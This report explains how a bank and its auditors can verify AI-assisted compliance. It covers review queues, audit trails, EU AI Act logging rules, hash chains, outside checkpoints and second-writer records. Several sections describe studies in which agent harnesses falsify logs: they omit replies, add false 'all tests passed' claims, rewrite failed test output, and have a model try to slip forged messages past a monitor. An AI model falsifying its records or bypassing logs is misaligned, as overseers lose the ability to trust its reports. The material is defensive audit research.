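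The bank's reviewers can dismiss a flag with one click, but to confirm a violation they have to explain it and ask a colleague to write to the customer. The bank could make the effort more equal by asking for a one-sentence reason for either decision. It should also decide in advance who can suspend the assistant's answers about funds. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds ten similar violations in a morning can only correct them one at a time while the assistant produces more.

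### What a click on "approve" proves

The article on Mondaq separates three things that companies often call "human review". The stated control is the rule, such as "a person reviews every escalated conversation before the bank writes to the customer". The operating control is the process for carrying it out: who reads the conversation, what they can see, how long they have and whether they can say no. The evidence of operation is what shows that the process worked in a given case or over a period. A bank can have an excellent rule but a queue too long for anyone to follow it, or have careful reviewers but be unable to prove that they are careful.

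A log entry that reads "approved, 14:32" shows that someone with the reviewer's password clicked a button, but not whether the reviewer read the customer's earlier messages, understood the criterion or noticed the sentence that mattered. The reviewer may also have lacked necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, approving a routine-looking command to install a program can authorise any code hidden inside it. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

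Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they have better information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people decided whether to allow actions by AI agents. Showing them the relevant evidence accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. Adding a summary of the action's consequences was associated with a further fall of very uncertain size. A confident but wrong summary could also create the automation bias it is meant to prevent, so each claim in it needs a link to the underlying evidence.

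A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how well they catch errors. About 94% of the bank's flags above 0.9 are correct, so a careful reviewer checking 50 of them should confirm about 47. Someone who confirms everything without reading will confirm 50, and someone who rejects three at random will also confirm 47. The bank can tell these reviewers apart only by comparing their verdicts with known answers, including cases where the judge's score was wrong.

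## What a compliance record must contain

The fields the bank needs in a compliance record depend on what it wants to be able to claim. It could add hundreds of fields to a record containing only "approved, 14:32" and still lack the one needed to settle a dispute.

### Starting from the claim

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when someone has fixed four things before checking it:

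- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the checker must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The claim "Our assistant is safe" has none of the four, so it fails before anyone opens a log. The idea comes from accountancy, where an auditor working under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, asks before taking a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Zhao puts more weight on who writes the records, because an AI agent often keeps the only log of its own actions and approvals.

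A claim that every action followed a policy can receive one of three verdicts. The claim is SUPPORTED if the evidence shows that the records captured every action the claim covers and that each action followed the policy. It is CONTRADICTED if the records establish even one violation. They can establish an omission, such as a missing approval, only if the log that should contain the missing item is complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the claim is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor must name the missing record.

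Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. A thousand good emails support it only if the auditor knows that the agent sent no others, because a single bad email would contradict it.

### Three emails from one firm

Zhao gives an example with records invented for teaching. A firm's AI agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but does not specify the policy version, the period or the records. Zhao rewrites the statement to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

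P-7 requires a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorisation server, a system the agent does not control. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao defends batch approvals by arguing that asking people to confirm each action separately may encourage automation bias.

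To check the claim, the auditor compares the agent's own log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The auditor needs these records because evidence that the firm had switched on an approval step would show only what the agent could do, not what it did.

The first email, tx-19, went out on 4 March. At 10:02:11 the server recorded that user Alvarez had approved a grant for the email's recipient and file. Three seconds later the agent logged an entry that refers to the same grant, and one second after that the gateway delivered a file with the same hash. The three records were written separately and agree, so this email met the policy. The March claim still requires the same match for every other email.

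On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address. Its log shows that someone using Alvarez's account clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the log contains no grant. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and has no grant covering the email, yet the gateway delivered it, which contradicts the March claim.

The policy requires an approval in a system outside the agent's control, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether Alvarez read the attachment and wanted to send it. A click recorded only by the agent's own interface is weak evidence that a person approved anything. If all approvals were recorded this way, an auditor could not tell a month of real approvals from a month of approvals the software had fabricated.

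For tx-31, the agent's log contains no grant and lacks the identifier that links its entries to those of other systems. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A person may have approved a grant, and the only evidence may have been in the lost log. The verdict for this email is therefore undecidable, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao would report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

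That separate report matters because, if auditors treated "undecidable" as harmless, a firm would be better off deleting the grant log than keeping one that proved a violation. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A company can settle this in its own decision rule, for instance by counting any email without a surviving grant as unapproved. This would penalize accidental losses, but it would remove the incentive to delete records.

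Nobody has yet tested how well auditors apply the method. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting some of the records and counting how many verdicts the auditors get wrong.

### Making the bank's claims auditable

Suppose the bank tells its regulator that it corrects bad advice promptly. An auditor could check a more specific version of that claim: "For every violation that a reviewer confirmed in November 2026 under version 3 of the advice policy, the bank posted a letter withdrawing the advice within five working days." The review software supplies the confirmed violations, and an outside mailing company supplies the posting dates. One late letter disproves the claim. If the mailing company has lost a day's records, the auditor can't determine whether the letters posted that day were on time.

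A claim about a rate needs a different rule. If the bank claims that fewer than 3% of conversations contain personal advice, one violation does not contradict the claim. The bank could call the claim supported if the whole 95% interval for the violation rate lies below 3%, contradicted if the whole interval lies above 3%, and undecidable otherwise. The claim is undecidable under the bank's Rogan-Gladen interval, 0.7% to 4.1%, and also under its PPI++ interval, about 2.1% to 3.1%, which extends only slightly above 3%.

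With a limit of 4%, the first method would leave the claim undecided and the second would support it. The bank therefore has to choose its method and sample before it sees the results. Otherwise it can run both methods and report whichever supports the claim.

### Why human decisions belong in the same trail

Suppose the bank's engineering tools show that new instructions for the assistant went live at 09:10 on 3 November, and a committee's minutes show that it approved them the same day. If the committee met at 14:00, customers used an unapproved version for nearly five hours. An auditor would find this only by putting both events on one timeline.

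Engineering tools already track data, code and settings, but they often leave out who approved a change and why. Published documentation usually describes a model as it was at release. To address these gaps, Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records technical events and human decisions in one sequence, with the same identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

Software automatically adds technical events to the record, such as training runs, evaluations and changes of settings. People add three kinds of decision: approvals, waivers and formal statements. An approval might authorise a release or the use of a dataset. A waiver allows a departure from a normal control, within a set time or scope. A formal statement records, for example, that an evaluation is complete. Each decision has an owner, a reason, a scope, any conditions and links to supporting documents.

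The record must also contain waivers, which are easy to overlook. A manager at the bank might allow a release on Monday although the regression tests will not finish until Friday. An auditor needs the waiver to see that someone accepted the risk and to check whether the tests did finish by Friday. Without it, the auditor would see only a release that broke the bank's own procedure.

A common format also lets a program check the order of events. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of the format for high-risk systems could require an approval before any deployment. The bank could run that check every night and find an unapproved release the next morning.

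In an imagined case of unsuitable mortgage guidance, investigators could retrieve every event involving the assistant around the date of the complaint. These events would show which version was live, what instructions it had, which customers could use it and who had authorised that. Investigators would still have to study the conversation and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad guidance, because a trail shows the order of events but not their causes. For example, complaints might rise the day after a change of instructions because of the change, or because a newspaper wrote about mortgages that morning.

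Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small software library to show that the design is feasible. It attaches to common training and serving tools and gives compliance staff a simple way to enter decisions without touching the application's code. Their cases are imagined, so they can't show how much time the design would save in a real investigation.

### A sample entry

The assistant told the customer with £20,000 to move most of it into a particular fund. The table shows what the bank might store about that customer.

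| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Number 48213, 9 November 2026, 14:12, with a hash of the text | Chat platform |
| Assistant | Version 3; model release of 30 September; instructions (prompt) version 41 | Chat platform |
| Judge | Version 6; judge's instructions version 12 | Judge service |
| Rule | Advice policy version 3, criterion 1 | Judge service |
| Score and threshold | 0.83 against 0.70, flagged | Judge service |
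| Selection | Random choice among scores from 0.7 to 0.9, with a 45% chance | Queue software |
| Reviewer | Number 17, 11 November, 10:20 to 10:27 | Review software |
| Verdict before seeing the score | Violation | Review software |
| Final verdict and reason | Violation: "Recommends a named fund because of her age and income" | Review software |
| Action | Letter 9071 withdrawing the advice, posted 12 November | Mailing company |
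| Retest | Test run 310, 19 November: no personal advice with instructions version 42 | Test system |
| Release | Head of compliance approved instructions version 42 on 20 November | Release system |

A field is useful if it helps settle a question that the rest of the record can't. The judge's version matters because the bank measured sensitivity and specificity for one version, and those figures may not apply to the next. The threshold matters because lowering it mid-month would raise the flag rate even if the assistant behaved the same way. The chance of selection lets the bank weight the verdict in its estimates. With a 45% chance, each reviewed conversation represents about 2.2 in this group.

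These facts accumulate over eleven days. The bank should record each new fact in its own entry, with a link to the earlier ones. If it added them to the first entry instead, a later reader could not tell what that entry had originally contained.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes software that works this way. The software links a conclusion to the model output behind it, and links that output to the documents the model used. It records a person's sign-off as an event in the same sequence. An auditor at the bank could start from the letter and follow the links back to the verdict, the score and the conversation. In Nakrani's tests, recording an event took 22 to 39 millionths of a second, so even a million events a month would probably need less than a minute of computing.

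The 96,000 conversations below the threshold need entries too, although most will have no reviewer, letter or retest. Without those entries, nobody could calculate the flag rate or draw a random sample of unflagged conversations. Flagged conversations that nobody read need a "not reviewed" label, since an auditor might mistake an empty field for a clean result.

An entry like this also contains a customer's age, income and savings. Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping only hashes and redacted summaries in the trail, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. This protects the customer, but if the bank later deletes the conversation, nobody can check whether the reviewer was right, even though the hash remains. The bank should keep the text for at least as long as it wants to be able to defend the verdict.

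### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main record-keeping duties on high-risk systems, which include two groups. Annex III covers particular uses, including employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The bank's savings assistant probably belongs to neither group, but software that assessed whether EU customers could repay a loan would fall under Annex III.

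*Article 12* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks, identifying substantial modifications and monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Makers of other high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, have to work out which events are relevant.

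*Article 14* requires a system's design to enable human overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can make exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

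The Act separates providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it. Providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to *Article 19* in activeMind.legal's copy of the Act, and *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months could easily be too short for a case like the mortgage complaint, which reached the bank months after the assistant's release. Banks may have to keep these logs longer, because they must store them with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

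Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A bank meets the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

*Article 72* comes closest to requiring a closed loop. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. According to *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the purpose is to let providers learn from experience and correct their systems in good time. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

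Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Union said it postponed them because standards and national authorities were not in place on time. A high-risk system on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

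Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general starting date, 2 August 2026, did not change. So, read literally, the duty to monitor already applies. But it probably has little practical effect until the later dates, when the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor begin to apply.

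### The unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details that the Act leaves open. Zhao checked four relevant drafts in September 2026.

| Draft | Subject | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems, international | Final draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, European | Under approval |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation of datasets and models, US | Initial public draft, July |
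| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems, US | Initial public draft, August |

Zhao could not read the two logging standards, so they may answer questions that the others leave open. The AI 300-1 template from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so a company could follow it fully without documenting its judge, threshold or review queue.

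A detailed list of required fields can still omit information needed to check compliance. A September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, sets out seven minimum fields for logs of AI agents. They include the action the agent requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. A log with all seven fields could show that the agent sent an email under a valid grant, but not whether the email went to the approved address.

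### Why keeping logs does not show compliance

Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events, but a company can meet that requirement while breaking the rules that the events concern. For example, a complete log of an assistant that gives illegal advice would be strong evidence of violations. The article also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, so two companies with equally large logs may be able to prove very different things.

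The entries may also be wrong or incomplete. Nakrani's software depends on people and programs having recorded events honestly, and Nakrani states that using it does not establish compliance with any regulation. If the judge service stored version 6 while version 5 was running, every later check would use the wrong version number. Whole events can also be missing. In Zhao's example, another email reached the gateway but never appeared in the agent's log.

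Some rules depend on meaning, so no log field can show whether they were followed. Zhao says the method cannot check such rules, and gives the example of a rule against disclosing identifying information. This is a serious limit for the bank, because its most important rule is of this kind. The bank's record can show the judge's scores and the reviewers' decisions, but not whether they were correct.

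A verdict also applies only to the policy in the claim. If the bank's policy forbids recommending funds but doesn't mention pensions, the assistant could follow it in every conversation and still break the law.

Human oversight is the hardest part to prove. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), warns companies against relying on an organisational chart as proof of it. It calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It adds that many companies have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

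The bank should also keep its reviewers' results on planted conversations in the same record, because the other contents may provide no evidence that reviewers understand the judge's limits or resist automation bias, as Article 14 intends.

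## Checking that a record is unaltered and complete

The bank's compliance record shows that a reviewer found a violation on 11 November and that a letter followed. A manager with access to the database could later change "violation" to "no violation", or delete the entry. An auditor therefore has to check that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them (integrity) and that the record contains every event it should (completeness). The auditor can check integrity mostly with cryptography, but checking completeness requires evidence from outside the log.

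### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A cryptographic hash function turns any text or file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters whether the input is one word or a year of conversations. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a SHA-256 collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash.

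Storing a hash beside each entry would not stop the manager, because he could edit the entry and recalculate its hash. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

hash of entry = H(hash of previous entry + text of entry)

The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge scored conversation 48213 at 0.83 | 0000 | 4b7e |
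| 2 | Reviewer 17 found a violation | 4b7e | c219 |
| 3 | Mailing company posted letter 9071 | c219 | 86fa |

If the manager changes entry 2 to "Reviewer 17 found no violation", its hash becomes, say, 1d03, but entry 3 still refers to c219, so the link breaks. If he puts 1d03 into entry 3, that entry's own hash changes too. To repair every link, he must recalculate all the later entries, but the chain will then no longer end in 86fa.

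Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with another also breaks a link. A forger can link an inserted entry correctly to the one before it, but Nakrani explains that the next genuine entry still refers to the entry that originally preceded it. In a test, Nakrani's software detected all 2,000 random edits, swaps, deletions and insertions. It checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 1.2 seconds.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different records can't end in the same hash unless someone has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. For two chains of equal length, the proof works backwards from the end. If the final hashes match but the inputs to the last step differ, those inputs are a collision. If the inputs are identical, the last entries and the hashes before them also match, so the same reasoning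 applies one step earlier. Because the records differ somewhere, this eventually leads to a collision. Anyone who has kept the 64-character final hash can therefore detect a change to any entry.

### Proving one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the final hash of a chain, an auditor also needs every later entry. That is slow, and it may reveal far more about other customers than the auditor needs to know. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains.

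Suppose four entries have hashes A, B, C and D. The next level contains H(A + B) and H(C + D), and hashing those two together gives the root. To prove that the third entry belongs to the tree, the bank supplies that entry, D and H(A + B). The auditor hashes the entry to get C, hashes C and D together to get H(C + D), then hashes H(A + B) and H(C + D) together and checks that the result matches the root.

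The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, can prove an entry's place among a million. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that sealed 100,000 records into a signed tree in about a tenth of a second. Checking one entry's proof took about four millionths of a second.

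### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

If the manager controls the whole log, he can change entry 2, recalculate every hash from there on and give the auditor a chain that passes every check. He can rebuild a Merkle tree in the same way. The auditor can catch him only by comparing the new final hash with an older one that the manager could not change.

The bank could email its latest hash to its outside auditor every night. This saved hash, called a checkpoint, protects only the entries before it. *CATP* (2026), which describes a logging and authorisation system for AI agents, reports a test with a log of 600 entries and an auditor who held a checkpoint from entry 400. When the testers cut the log to 350 entries, it still passed its own check, but the auditor could see that entries were missing. When they cut it to 550, it passed both its own check and the auditor's. The bank has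 about 3,300 conversations a day, so a nightly checkpoint would leave up to a day's worth exposed, and an hourly one would leave about 140.

A checkpoint also makes it harder to show different histories to different people. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) made ten false branches of a log, each a valid chain. Checking the chains alone exposed none of them, but comparing them with outside checkpoints exposed all ten.

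The bank could send its checkpoints to a timestamping authority, which signs each hash with the time, or to a public log that only accepts additions. According to *Mandato* (2026), EU law presumes the integrity of checkpoints with a "qualified" timestamp or seal from an approved provider. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. They estimate that checkpointing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The bank already answers to an auditor and a regulator, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

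### Entries lost before they are stored

An entry can also be lost without tampering. If the assistant answers a customer and the server crashes before the software writes the log entry, the customer has the advice but the bank has no record of it. Beshane points out that no cryptography can solve this, because a system that answers before it has stored anything can't guarantee that the evidence will survive a crash.

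Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt with each decision, stating whether the record had reached permanent storage. If a write fails, the system stops instead of skipping a number in its sequence, and after a restart it checks the sequence for gaps. With four workers, waiting for storage reduced throughput from about 27,200 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Much of that delay was queueing, because the system stores one record at a time. With a single worker, the median was about 4 milliseconds.

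The bank should still store each entry before it answers. Even with 20 replies per conversation, it would write only two million entries a month, or less than one a second on average, and no customer would notice a delay of 16 milliseconds. A service with thousands of requests a second might have to accept that a crash could erase its most recent records, and it should disclose this risk in its receipts.

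A customer's software could keep the receipt and later challenge the bank to produce the matching entry. But the system issues receipts only for requests that pass through it. Even an accurate receipt depends on the storage hardware working as its maker describes.

### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Zhao gives an example from the firm whose policy requires an approved grant for every external email with an attachment. The firm hands over a log that the agent's side signed and chained, and every signature and hash is valid. The log lists three such emails, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, delivered four from the agent's account.

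The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the logging software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorisation server has no matching grant. Zhao's verdict on the email is "undecidable" because the firm would need another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway, to establish who sent it. The auditor would not have known about the fourth email without the gateway's log.

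Zhao also proves that better cryptography can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and logs them. If it had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log, the log would be identical. The hashes, signatures and any checkpoints would be identical too, because the software would calculate them from the same two entries.

An auditor who sees only these records must give the same verdict in both cases. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The gateway's log lets the auditor tell the histories apart because it contains two emails in the first and three in the second. If the log of grants is also complete, the third email contradicts the firm's claim.

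An auditor with the log and checkpoints from *Mandato* can verify at most that the log still contains every decision that reached it. *Mandato* overstates this by claiming that the auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator.

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing observers outside an agent's control at points such as model calls and tool calls. Each observer numbers the events it records, so deleting entry 42 leaves a gap between 41 and 43. If the agent numbered the entries itself, it could omit an action without leaving a gap. The design can't reveal actions that take a route without an observer, and nobody has built it yet.

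Zhao's proof doesn't cover claims about a rate, which can still hold when some entries are missing if the bank knows how many. Suppose the company that supplies the bank's model has a record of 60 conversations that are missing from the bank's record of 100,000. Even if all 60 were violations, they would raise the bank's violation rate by only about 0.06 percentage points. Without an outside count, the bank can't calculate how much missing entries could change that rate.

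### Whether a careful reader can spot a false record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined these problems in AI agents that write software. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. The study examined the source code of sixteen harnesses and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had only an append-only log that the harness wrote itself, and the other thirteen did not have even that.

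Language models made these assessments and had to quote the code that supported each one. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. People did not recheck this finding. The study covered only harnesses with public source code, so commercial chat platforms like the bank's may differ.

Dai and colleagues then made one harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never written. The harness's hash chain still verified on all 28 runs, because the harness had computed the hashes from the falsified log.

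Logs can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained an option it didn't accept. In one set of 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the logs. The missing calls affected 19 logs, none of which showed any sign of a gap.

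To test whether readers notice such problems, the study removed, changed or added one message in a copy of each of 115 logs. Three models and a panel of people then judged whether each log had been altered.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

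Gemini caught far more alterations, but it also flagged far more genuine logs as altered. On Youden's J, which accounts for both kinds of error, Gemini (0.43) and Claude (0.44) did about equally well, and both did better than the human panel (0.27). The size of the alteration made little difference to Claude's results.

The researchers refined the alterations until a strong model comparing the two versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one, so readers might catch cruder forgeries more often. The people on the panel were volunteers who knew the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

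Even an excellent reader would struggle to detect clean omissions, for the reason given in Zhao's proof. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether logs were faithful, it doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones.

The three models could still use the logs to correctly identify the fault that the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. An auditor who gets a clear and plausible explanation from a log could easily make the same mistake.

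### What a second writer catches

A second writer is a party or component outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues placed one at two points that a harness can't avoid, where it logged every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. Software then checked each record against the other to find messages missing from the harness's log, as well as invented or rewritten messages in that log, which had no match in the second writer's record.

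In the strongest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before making 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 added messages, 16 of 17 changed ones and 29 of 30 removed ones. It flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs as containing false text. It reported missing messages in 15 of them, all tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. The rules also flagged every log when the researchers compared it with the record of a different task, so they were not simply too lenient.

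In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but its false alarms depended heavily on the rules for exempting text that harnesses legitimately add. With only the exemptions that the researchers had named in advance, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. After they added more, it wrongly flagged only one. A company would probably need to adjust the rules in a similar way for each log format. Zero false alarms in 84 logs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, which for the bank would mean 3,500 wrongly flagged conversations a month.

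The researchers also gave a model the rules and the second writer's record and asked it to get false messages past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. In a second round, a stricter version of the rules caught all 50 attempts but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs in one format.

In the hardest case, the harness changed the output of a failed test to "passed" before either the model or the log received it, so the second writer's copy of the messages contained the same false result. The operating system separately recorded whether the test program ended in failure. Those records exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 runs with unaltered output. The bank has a similar safeguard for its letters. If its software wrongly reported to both the assistant and the log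 that a letter had gone out, the mailing company's records would show that it hadn't.

### What a second writer costs and cannot see

The second writer adds little technical overhead. It took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format, and added about a millisecond to each model call. Its record needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's log, but in practice it used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the system kept each version.

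Finding someone independent to keep the second record may be harder. If the same people at the bank control both records, they can alter both. Dai and colleagues therefore compared their second record with the copies that the model's provider had stored, and all 708 calls matched exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The bank's own model provider might be able to keep the second record, but the contract would have to require it to keep copies and release them to an auditor.

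A second writer also can't record anything that doesn't pass through its observation points. For example, the harness doesn't send the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the record of messages can't show whether someone changed that output. This is why the comparison missed one rewrite in the GPT-5.5 runs. At the bank, a copy of the chat traffic wouldn't include advice that an employee gave by phone.

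A full second copy also means that another organisation holds customers' private conversations. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) similarly suggests protecting only the records that matter most. The bank's second writer could store the conversation number, the time and a hash of each reply. This would reveal a missing or altered reply, but the original couldn't be restored from the hash, and a harmless change such as an extra space would look like tampering.

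### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

People in the EU and the UK can ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as records the company must keep by law. If the bank had put the customer's conversation directly into its hash chain, it couldn't delete the text without breaking the chain.

If the chain holds only a hash of the text, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest, the bank can delete the text and every link can still be verified. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a control system for AI agents that similarly clears the encrypted contents of an entry but leaves the entry in place.

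However, a plain hash may not protect the customer. Beshane warns that hashing doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. If the chain contains a hash of the customer's age, anyone can hash every number from 18 to 100 and see which one matches. A short standard reply is also easy to guess, though a whole conversation is much harder.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, strongly discourages storing personal data on a blockchain as plain text in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). One alternative it describes is to store the original data elsewhere and put a keyed hash, calculated using a secret key, on the blockchain. If the bank used a different random key for each entry and destroyed it together with the text, nobody could test guesses against the hash that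 remained. Parts of the guidelines don't cover a chain that one organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB says its safeguards may still be useful there.

The EDPB also warns that a code replacing an identifier can still be personal data. Conversation number 48213 would still identify the customer if another of the bank's systems linked it to her account, so the bank would have to remove that link too.

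Bindschaedler and colleagues use encryption instead. Each entry has its own key, and destroying that key makes the entry unreadable. But their software derives these keys from a single key for the whole batch, so deleting only the customer's key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can recreate it. The bank would also have to destroy or replace the batch key while keeping the other entries readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the law.

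The bank also has to erase the second writer's copy and avoid repeating the data in its record of the deletion. According to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026), Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for storing excessive information about erasure requests in its logs. The bank could record the deletion as "Text of conversation 48213 erased under request 212", without the customer's name or the reason for her request.

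A dishonest manager could still delete evidence of a violation and claim to be fulfilling a privacy request. The bank can guard against this by having its data protection officer keep the requests in a separate system that the manager can't change. An auditor could then check that every deletion has a matching request.

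## Proving which model was tested and what it scored

The bank's compliance record names the model release of 30 September, but the bank has to trust its supplier about which model that was. The supplier runs the model on its own computers and keeps the weights (the model's learned numbers) secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a supplier could save money by giving the customer worse service, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or cutting the time the model spends reasoning. If the supplier does this only occasionally, the customer can't detect it from the replies alone.

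An auditor may keep the test secret too, because a supplier that had the questions could train its model on them. An outsider then sees a score, such as 98%, but not the model or the questions. Either secure hardware or a mathematical proof can show that a particular model got that score on a particular test, without revealing the model or the test to the outsider.

### A test inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software started in the enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks on an attestation. The receiver checks that the signature traces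 back to the chip's manufacturer, that the software's hash matches an approved version, and that the attestation includes a fresh random number the receiver supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to run a test when the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The enclave starts from public software that anyone can inspect, creates a new encryption key and attests to both.
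2. The model's owner checks the attestation, then uploads the weights in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
3. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that runs and scores the test.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes all of this. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the auditor's code can interfere with the hashes.
5. The code returns one overall result. The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

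The test hides the questions from the model's owner and the weights from the auditor. If the owner later claims the score for a different model, the hashes won't match.

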